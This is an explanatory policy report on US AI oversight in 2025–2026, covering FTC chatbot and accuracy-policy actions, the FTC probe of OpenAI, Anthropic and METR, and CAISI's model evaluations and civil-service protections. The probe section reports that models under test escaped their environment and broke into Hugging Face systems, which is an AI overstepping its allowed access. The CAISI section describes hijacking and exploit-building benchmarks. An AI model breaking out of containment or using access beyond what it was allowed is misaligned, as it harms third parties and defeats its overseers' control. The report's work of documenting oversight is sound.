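Ferguson's FTC has been more active on chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, especially for children. On September 11, 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test these products, make money from them and limit their use by minors. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require reports for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, though staff can use what they learn in later cases.

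In January 2025, four days before Biden left office, the FTC's Democratic majority referred a complaint to the Justice Department about Snap's chatbot and its risks to young users. Ferguson published a statement opposing the referral. Eight months later, the FTC under Ferguson included Snap in its study of the same subject, so he evidently shared some of the concern but preferred to gather evidence first. The FTC has no deadline for publishing its findings, and it is unclear how far the study has progressed.

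### A policy statement against state AI laws

The clearest example of White House direction is the FTC's draft policy on what the agency calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The FTC published a draft on July 1, 2026, well past the deadline. Ferguson said in the announcement that public comments would help the commission write a policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI (FTC (2026)).

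The draft's argument has three steps, according to Inside Privacy (2026). First, AI companies lead consumers to expect accurate and objective answers. Second, a company that secretly designs its model to pursue another aim, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them. Third, if a state law pushes the company to do this, federal law may preempt that law. Honest mistakes generally do not count as deception, and a company can protect itself with a prominent disclosure.

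The draft's example is Colorado's AI law, which can make developers liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products. Colorado had already repealed the original version, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), so the draft refers to the revised law of May 2026.

Fentonmiller (2026) objected in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and argued that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model says. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Fentonmiller's first point is awkward for Ferguson because he had criticized the Rytr complaint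 for not showing that anyone published a false review. Ferguson could reply that deception does not require proof of injury, and that the FTC would still have to prove a misleading claim in each case.

The draft could also affect safety work. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states that a disclosure must make clear that the company is prioritizing "objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A model that quietly gives weaker answers to questions about dangerous viruses might fit that description. The risk is probably small for open refusals, because most developers already publish their safety policies, but it is larger for safeguards that work better when users don't know about them.

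The comment period closed on July 31, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, listed the FTC as processing the comments starting that day. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final statement. A final statement would not bind judges, but companies could learn from it which cases the FTC wants to bring.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, after a report in the New York Post, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

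The investigation's starting date bears on the FTC's motive. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) puts the start in summer 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their enclosed environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the FTC was already investigating by the time of that disclosure. Capelouto and Gold put the start before the break-in. If they are right, the break-in is the best-known reason for the investigation but cannot have been the original one. The investigation also began fairly close to the June export letter to Anthropic and the *Slaughter* ruling, though nothing public connects them.

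The FTC confirmed the investigation one day after leading AI companies signed the White House accord, in which they promised to police themselves. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that the FTC can enforce such promises (Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. The FTC might therefore use Section 5 to penalize companies that break the accord, which has no penalties of its own, but the FTC chair would decide whether to do so.

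The FTC sent the first formal demands on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. OpenAI replied that safety was a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the press reports.

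The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the same day the company was pitching its share offering to investors. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. It had also warned them of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The offering went ahead in November. By early December, the FTC had announced no complaint against either company.

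### Consumer protection or political pressure?

The document demands look like ordinary consumer protection, since they cover subjects that section 5 reaches and went to OpenAI as well as Anthropic. On the day the FTC sent them, eight states, whose officials the president does not control, sued OpenAI over its products under their own consumer protection laws. Khan's FTC had also investigated OpenAI in 2023, over data security and false statements about people. Ferguson could pursue the Hugging Face incident without contradicting his position on Rytr. The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool, while in the Hugging Face incident the developer was running the models itself and actual damage followed. At a Reuters event on September 25, he rejected the argument that an AI agent's independence excuses the company that gave it instructions. The FTC would still have to show an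 injury to consumers, and the direct victim was another company.

Other facts suggest political pressure. Walker reported that Ferguson has accused AI firms of frightening Americans so that policymakers will build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. This complaint is about the firms' political advocacy, and Anthropic is a prominent advocate of stricter rules. Ferguson also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which negotiates with the companies he is investigating. METR is an odd target for a consumer protection case because it sells nothing to the public, although it may simply hold useful evidence about the incidents.

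The FTC named Anthropic but not the other companies, which shows unequal publicity but not necessarily unequal treatment. Curi therefore went too far in writing that the focus on Anthropic "appears to confirm" the company's warning of disproportionate scrutiny. The warning itself is weak evidence, because companies selling shares have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) observed that they routinely warn about changes in policy. The FTC's openness about the investigation is unusual but has precedents, such as its confirmation in 2018 that it was investigating Facebook.

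The political reading is plausible, though, because a federal judge has already found something like it. In May 2025, Ferguson's FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on extremist posts on Elon Musk's platform X. In *Media Matters for America v. FTC* (2025), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand because she concluded it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. She relied partly on the hostility that Ferguson and some of his staff had expressed toward such groups before the investigation.

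The same kinds of evidence would help here:

- **The text of the demands.** Questions about incidents and advertisements would fit either reading. Questions about lobbying, donations or support for state AI laws would be hard to explain as consumer protection. If a company asks the FTC to cancel a demand, its petition normally becomes public.
- **How the investigation began.** A staff memo about a misleading safety claim would favor the ordinary reading, and a request from the White House would favor the political one.
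- **Treatment of similar companies.** Google, Meta and xAI also run AI agents. If one of them had comparable incidents and received no demand, the FTC would owe an explanation.
- **How it ends.** A consent order about testing and disclosure would match the stated purpose. It would look very different if the FTC dropped the matter just after Anthropic gave way in some unrelated dispute with the administration.

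On present evidence, the FTC had sufficient legal grounds to ask both companies for documents. Those grounds make it harder to explain the timing and publicity of the testimony demand, which could be the result of carelessness, pressure or coincidence. Officials can have a sound case against a company and still have chosen that company for political reasons.

### A commission without dissents

A minority commissioner would have had access to the confidential staff memos and been well placed to judge between these readings. By law, no more than three of the five commissioners can belong to the president's party, but the president does not have to fill the other seats.

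| FTC action | Date | Vote | Published dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay settlement | September 2024 | 5–0 | No |
| Rytr settlement | September 2024 | 3–2 | Yes, from both Republicans |
| Companion chatbot study | September 2025 | 3–0 | No |
| Cancellation of the Rytr order | December 2025 | 2–0 | No |
| Draft policy on AI accuracy | July 2026 | 2–0 | No |

A unanimous vote by two Republicans is weak evidence that a decision is sound. The DoNotPay vote is better evidence because it included commissioners who disagreed on many other issues.

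Dissents also have a practical use, best illustrated by the Rytr case. Ferguson lost in 2024, but his dissent detailed what he thought was wrong with the complaint, and fifteen months later he and Meador relied on it to cancel the order. Nobody inside the FTC wrote a similar account of why the order should have stayed, so a future Democratic majority will have to work one out for itself. Courts are also worse off without dissents, which can alert judges to gaps in the evidence. Outside critics such as Fentonmiller can supply some of this analysis for a public document like the accuracy policy, but not for a confidential investigation, because they have no access to the file.

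## What has happened to the government's AI testing center?

CAISI still tests frontier models, but since spring 2026 the White House has had much more say over who runs it and what it publishes. The center lost two directors within about three months, and administration officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations. It has since released several evaluations of Chinese models but none devoted to an American one. CAISI cannot compel companies to act, so its influence depends on its findings and who can read them.

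### From safety institute to standards center

CAISI, first called the AI Safety Institute, was created in November 2023, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised Biden on economic policy. Under Kelly, the institute drafted a guide for developers on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and trade groups submitted comments, such as SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart also tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

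Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the center's name. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and promised that the center would no longer hold innovators back. According to SSTI's summary of the announcement, the center's new mission was to be the industry's main point of contact in the government. It would also lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The word "demonstrable" seems meant to exclude more speculative dangers.

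The center kept testing models after its name changed, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) pointed out, although many observers took the new name to mean that it would give up safety work and help the industry move faster. Its published work, however, focused more on China. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks on subjects including global competition in AI.

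The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed much less. NIST's current mission statement is close to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What an evaluation consists of

CAISI evaluates a model by giving it a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and comparing its score with those of other models. Most benchmarks measure ability, for instance at repairing software or solving hacking puzzles. Others measure safeguards, for instance whether a model refuses malicious requests or whether an attacker can take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email.

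CAISI accesses American models through cloud services. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the files needed to run them, so CAISI runs its own copies.

Between the first renaming and June 2026, the center published three major evaluations, all of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a Moonshot AI model that was the most capable from China when it came out that November. The third evaluation, published in May 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also published advice on testing methods, including a draft guide opened to public comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The center had completed more than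 40 evaluations by May, so most of its results were unpublished even before it was told to stop publishing.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is a good example of the method. CAISI compared the model with three American ones on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which made it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's reported scores. When models worked as agents, CAISI controlled how much text they could process, so that none could score higher just by working for longer.

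| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
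| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Math contest (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The table omits the cheaper OpenAI model GPT-5.4 mini and two more math contests on which these three models all scored at least 94 percent.

CAISI calculates the overall score with a method adapted from educational testing, called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

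p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. It then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance.

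CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The model did well on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report and worse on several that the report left out. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make the model look bad. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favor, that the model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

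The eight-month figure is imprecise because it depends on how the subjects are weighted. DeepSeek's model nearly matched Opus 4.6 in science and beat it in math, so most of the gap comes from hacking, abstract reasoning and one of the two programming tests. Readers can check this because CAISI published the individual scores along with the overall result.

### Directors, money and staff

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Axios reported that he left the job after four days. MeriTalk, summarizing reporting by The Washington Post, said officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models.

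Commerce Department officials gave Mitchell a different account. They said the department had picked someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring paperwork. They said it had decided to "move in a different direction".

The two accounts conflict over whether Burns had really started the job, but not over the reason, because the department didn't give one. Concern about conflicts of interest would have been reasonable, since CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors. Officials in that position usually stay out of decisions about their former employer, though that would have been awkward for the head of such a small center. If the Post's account is right, the White House has made the job harder to fill, because a large share of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

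Fall had a more conventional background. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent almost four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned from the center after three months. A Commerce Department official told reporters that his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In its April statement, the department had called him "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit.

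Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of CAISI. He had been sworn in as director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, on June 30, and now runs both. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, compared with around $80 million for its British counterpart. Staff numbers are harder to find. ABC News mentioned departures without saying how many, and two of the center's teams were not hiring, according to a NIST page updated on September 30. One, Frontier Assessment, develops methods for measuring what AI agents can do, and the other manages agreements with AI companies.

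### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed his executive order on advanced AI, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI could continue testing and sharing results with other agencies. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's reporting, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director.

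Cairncross worked in the White House and did not supervise the Commerce Department. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) helps explain how he could give CAISI orders. It cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that around April Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to help manage the center. If that is right, Cairncross already had the commerce secretary's permission by June. The White House did not have to dismiss anyone or change any law to help run the center.

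The official reason was growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could threaten national security by helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Rivalry between offices may also have played a part. Some officials told the Journal that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House did not settle the matter when it told the Journal that AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort".

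The security argument has some merit, but officials could have removed sensitive material or delayed its publication without stopping every report. A detailed account of how a model broke into a web browser could help an attacker do the same. CAISI might also have revealed part of the design of the June order's classified tests by publishing results from similar ones. But its public reports contain mostly scores and general descriptions of methods. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that a model solved 32 percent of a set of hacking puzzles, especially if anyone can download the model and try it.

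Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26. Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick only a copy, although CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department. Budd supported giving the NSA a role in testing, but argued that it should work with CAISI because CAISI had earned the trust of American developers and its published findings helped other researchers. He emphasized its reports about China, which had warned businesses of security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He cautiously asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", to allow publication.

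Budd's letter is evidence that the objections did not come only from Trump's opponents or people who want stricter regulation. OpenAI had also called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's story. But neither asked the government to publish damaging findings about American companies, and Budd's main examples were Chinese.

### What CAISI has published since

CAISI was publishing again within six weeks of the Journal's story. It finished an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 8 and released it on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Six days later, CAISI and the British institute published a joint evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and new guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

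The November story on ABC News that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too sweeping. CAISI has resumed publishing evaluations of Chinese models but has not published one devoted to an American model. The instruction can't fully explain the lack of American evaluations, because the center also published none between the 2025 renaming and June 2026. Officials may have canceled CAISI's planned reports on American models, but nobody outside the government can tell.

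The July reports do include American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, a test that gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and has it try to build a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 percent. CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards turned off. It published this hacking score for Mythos a month after officials reportedly paused publication because of worries about models like it. Either someone had relaxed the instruction, or it had never covered reports of this kind.

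The joint report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attack. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it a way in, although the simulated network had no defenders.

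That information is useful to a company defending its network, and CAISI published it four days before Moonshot was due to let anyone download the model. It is hard to see why an equally careful report on an American model would be too dangerous to release once that model was on sale.

### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information had earlier reported the plan, citing a White House official who blamed problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The report did not name the three officials.

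The two former officials in the Associated Press's November story who described CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. The two reports came from people with different motives, so their agreement about the general direction is some evidence for it, but they do not establish that the three officials have moved. Trump has since replaced Cairncross, so part of the arrangement may have changed.

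An informal reporting line can matter more than a formal one. If Lutnick signed an order transferring CAISI to the White House, members of Congress could read it and ask him about it. With an informal arrangement, they may not know whom to ask, because Lutnick is legally responsible for the center but someone in the White House may decide which models it tests first or whether a report is ready.

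There are good arguments for moving CAISI closer. The June order put the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the classified tests, which left CAISI at risk of being sidelined. That cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The government probably needs CAISI's testers, and they can't do much good if the people deciding how to respond to a dangerous model never see their results. Some supporters also told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, though the administration has not announced any new funding.

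The main argument for keeping CAISI at a distance from the White House is that people have to believe its findings. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or soften them to please the tech industry. It might also want harsher findings about a company it is fighting with. Suppose CAISI found that Anthropic's newest model was much more dangerous than OpenAI's. If the testers reported to a White House in a dispute with Anthropic, many people would suspect politics, even if the testers had done everything right. They might also discount a reassuring finding about a company on good terms with the president. Foreign governments and businesses already have reason to wonder whether an American agency will be fair to Chinese models.

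Distance from officials who might want a finding changed also protects the staff. Testers can more easily stand by an unwelcome finding if such an official has to go through the director of NIST than if the official is their own boss. This protection is limited, because the commerce secretary can overrule NIST and the president can dismiss both the secretary and the director.

No public evidence indicates that anyone in the White House has changed a CAISI finding. CAISI's published reports include findings favorable to the foreign companies they cover. CAISI found that DeepSeek had lower costs, that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. But these reports all came out before the accounts of the new reporting line, and a finding that embarrassed a favored American company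 would be a much better test of CAISI's independence.

White House officials need to see CAISI's results quickly, but they don't need to supervise the people who write them up. CAISI could keep officials informed with regular briefings. The case for a new reporting line is stronger if the Commerce Department was failing to pass information on, as the White House official suggested, but even then fixing the briefings would be simpler. CAISI could also protect itself by committing in advance to a publication schedule, as it already does with its benchmarks. Officials could still break the schedule, but outsiders would notice.

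### What outsiders can no longer check

Developers' claims about their models are harder to check without published evaluations. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as falling between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that Z.ai could not have trained it on. The public rarely has a government result to compare with American companies' claims about their models' abilities or how reliably the models refuse dangerous requests.

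Outsiders also cannot check CAISI's work when its evaluations are secret. One July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent on ExploitBench, and the other gave it 24 percent. The difference is small and probably comes from how the testers set up the runs, but readers could spot it because both reports were public. CAISI also disclosed that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in math without a special prompt from its developer. Choices such as whether to use that prompt can change a model's ranking. If CAISI made a serious mistake in a secret evaluation, only a few officials and perhaps the developer could catch it.

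The public also can't tell whether the government acted on what it learned. If CAISI warned that a new model gives real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, the developer would be free to release it anyway, and the public would not know about the warning. Published scores wouldn't prove that the government had treated rival developers fairly, but they would give the companies, Congress and the press a starting point for checking.

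Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Developers share unreleased models by choice, and they might stop if the center published the results immediately. The center therefore has reason to wait until a model is on sale and to leave out details that would help attackers. In 2024 the center, under its old name, published its findings on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and both companies kept working with it.

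## How easily can career scientists and outside advisers be removed?

CAISI's engineers have better legal protection than its directors, but most of that protection starts only after a year or more in the job. To fire an established career scientist, NIST needs a reason it can defend on appeal. It can dismiss a recent hire with little more than written notice, and outside advisers have almost no protection. Most of NIST's recent staff losses seem to have come from people leaving without being fired.

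### What protects an established employee

Most federal scientists get their jobs through open competition, in which the agency advertises the post and ranks applicants on ability. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, the agency can remove them only for a cause that will "promote the efficiency of the service", which usually means misconduct or poor performance. It must give the employee written notice and a chance to reply. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal personnel disputes, and after that to a federal court.

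Separate rules ban discrimination, nepotism and retaliation against whistleblowers. The Office of Special Counsel, a small watchdog agency, investigates complaints under those rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). A NIST engineer with ten years' service who reported an unwelcome test result could therefore make a dismissal slow and expensive, but would find it much harder to stop a manager from assigning them to different work.

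These rights protect employees less if the bodies that enforce them are weak. In February 2025 Trump fired a Democratic member of the appeals board and the head of the Office of Special Counsel. The board then went several months without enough members to decide appeals. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the leaders of both bodies at will.

A new rule also lets the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, bypass the board. OPM can declare a current employee unsuitable for federal work, order the employee's agency to remove them and hear the appeal itself. AFGE, the largest union of federal employees, sued over the rule in August 2026, and the case is at an early stage.

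### New hires and fixed terms

New employees serve a probationary period, during which they have few appeal rights. The period normally lasts one year for jobs filled by open competition and two years for most jobs exempt from that requirement. NIST can extend it to three years for some scientists. Since April 2025, agencies have also had to certify that keeping a probationary employee serves the public interest, or the job ends.

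In February 2025, federal agencies fired about 25,000 probationary workers, many with form letters that blamed their performance. That September, Judge William Alsup ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had acted unlawfully. He ordered agencies to correct the workers' files but not to rehire them. On appeal in August 2026, government lawyers argued that OPM had acted within its authority and that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

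A group of states also sued, and in April 2025 a Maryland judge ordered 20 agencies to undo the dismissals. An appeals court suspended that order eight days later and threw it out in September, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Mass Firings of Probationary Employees, Maryland v. U.S. Dept of Agriculture*. The Commerce Department fired affected workers again soon after the suspension.

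This matters more for AI than for most fields because so many of the government's AI specialists were new. Biden had ordered agencies in 2023 to recruit them quickly. OPM let agencies hire some of them directly, without ranking the applicants, and appoint others for limited periods outside the competitive system. Employees hired directly can still gain full protection after probation. But the testing center was only 14 months old when Trump took office. Unless its employees had transferred from other federal jobs, many were still on probation.

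An employee on a fixed four-year appointment can gain appeal rights during the term but has no right to renewal. NIST could therefore remove a whole team of testers by declining to renew their appointments, without having to criticize anyone's work.

### Layoffs and paid departures

An agency can also abolish jobs because of a budget cut, a shortage of work or a reorganization. In this kind of layoff, called a reduction in force, the agency does not have to show that anyone did anything wrong. It must rank employees by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance, and normally give 60 days' notice. Employees can appeal if the agency breaks these rules or its stated reason is a pretext, but not just because they think the cut was unwise. The ranking favors long service, so staff at a young office such as CAISI would rank low.

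Courts have slowed layoffs more than they have stopped them. In 2025 a judge in California blocked the administration's plans for large layoffs, but the Supreme Court suspended that order. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union that brought the case with other groups, reports that agencies never carried out most of the layoffs they had withdrawn. In September 2026 the union also won a settlement that requires agencies to drop plans to lay people off during government shutdowns.

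The administration has avoided some disputes over removal by paying people to leave. In early 2025 it offered most federal employees their salaries until the end of September if they resigned. Those who accepted had no dismissal to appeal. The offer was probably most attractive to people who could easily find other work, such as AI specialists.

### Firing career staff under the Constitution

The administration has relied on a much broader argument to fire immigration judges and other Justice Department employees, citing Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. If Article II overrides the civil service laws, NIST could fire any engineer at any time, and the rules on probation and notice would hardly matter.

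Courts have so far been skeptical of the argument. Judge Jesse Furman rejected it in October 2026, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). In early December, another judge let a fired immigration judge's lawsuit go ahead (Wagner 2026).

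Neither decision binds other courts. The more important case is at the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals from the Merit Systems Protection Board. Its judges usually sit in panels of three, but in June the full court agreed to consider Article II firings (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). The court's ruling would apply to career staff across the country, including those at NIST.

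*Slaughter* left the question open, and there is a good reason to treat engineers differently from FTC commissioners. An engineer who measures how well a model writes malicious code does not decide whom to sue or what rules to issue, and under older precedents may be an ordinary employee rather than an "officer." The case for presidential control is stronger for career officials who exercise real authority, and the administration created a new job category with them in mind.

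### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

The appeal rights in the 1978 Act do not cover positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". For decades presidents applied those words to political appointees. In October 2020 Trump signed an order that also applied them to career staff, in a new category called Schedule F.

The order's criteria were so broad that a job might qualify if it involved supervising lawyers, or just viewing or circulating draft regulations. *The Return of Schedule F* (Bednar, 2025) describes how differently agencies interpreted the criteria. The White House budget office wanted to move 415 of its 610 employees, while the Treasury said none of its positions qualified. Nobody had been moved when Biden revoked the order in 2021. In 2024 Biden's OPM adopted a rule that limited the exception to political appointees and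 let career staff keep their appeal rights if an agency reclassified them.

Trump revived the category on his first day back in office and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. OPM proposed a rule in April 2025. About 94 percent of the public comments opposed it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026), although people who would lose protections are more likely than others to comment. OPM issued the final rule in February 2026, and Trump moved the first positions into the category in June.

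Trump's Schedule Policy/Career order covered about 8,000 employees. Agencies had suggested including about 50,000 positions, or 2 percent of the federal workforce (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*). Roughly 97 percent of the positions covered by the order were at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale, or above (FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*). The president can add more positions by signing another order.

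Employees in the new category keep their jobs when the president changes, and agencies must still hire for these posts on merit. But they lose:

- the right to advance notice of a dismissal and to an appeal before the Merit Systems Protection Board;
- the separate protections for employees accused of poor performance;
- the Office of Special Counsel's help against retaliation and political discrimination;
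- severance pay, if the agency gives misconduct or poor performance as its reason.

OPM still forbids political firings and retaliation against whistleblowers. But the employing agency now enforces those bans, according to OPM's announcement (2026), so an employee who thinks their agency's head fired them for political reasons would have to complain to that same agency.

### The government's case and the objections

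The government's main argument is that voters elect a president to carry out a program, and career officials who dislike that program can delay or weaken it. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025) accepted that most employees do their jobs faithfully, but called it "well documented" that many others put their own preferences first.

The White House's June order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), also makes a practical argument, citing surveys in which barely two-fifths of supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. Supervisors may be too pessimistic, but those who expect a dismissal to fail are unlikely to attempt one. The surveys support faster procedures for all federal jobs more than they support abolishing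 appeals for policy jobs.

Unions expect political firings. The June order also directs agencies to set aside bonuses for staff in the new category, and AFGE objected that employees who please the administration could earn more while others could lose their jobs without warning (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). Its president also said workers would be afraid to report waste and mismanagement. That fear could matter even if no one is fired for speaking up, because a policy adviser has to decide whether to object before knowing how the agency will react.

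The legal objection is about what Congress meant in 1978. Bednar pointed out that a Senate committee described the exception as covering jobs then held by low-level political appointees, and that several later statutes use the same words to define a political appointee. OPM replied that courts should follow a law's text, not the committee reports behind it. The history favors the challengers, but the text helps them less, because Congress did not write "political appointee" in the exception and some career officials do make policy. Even Bednar accepted that the president can create some version of the category. The challengers may have their strongest case against particular jobs on the list that have little to do with policy.

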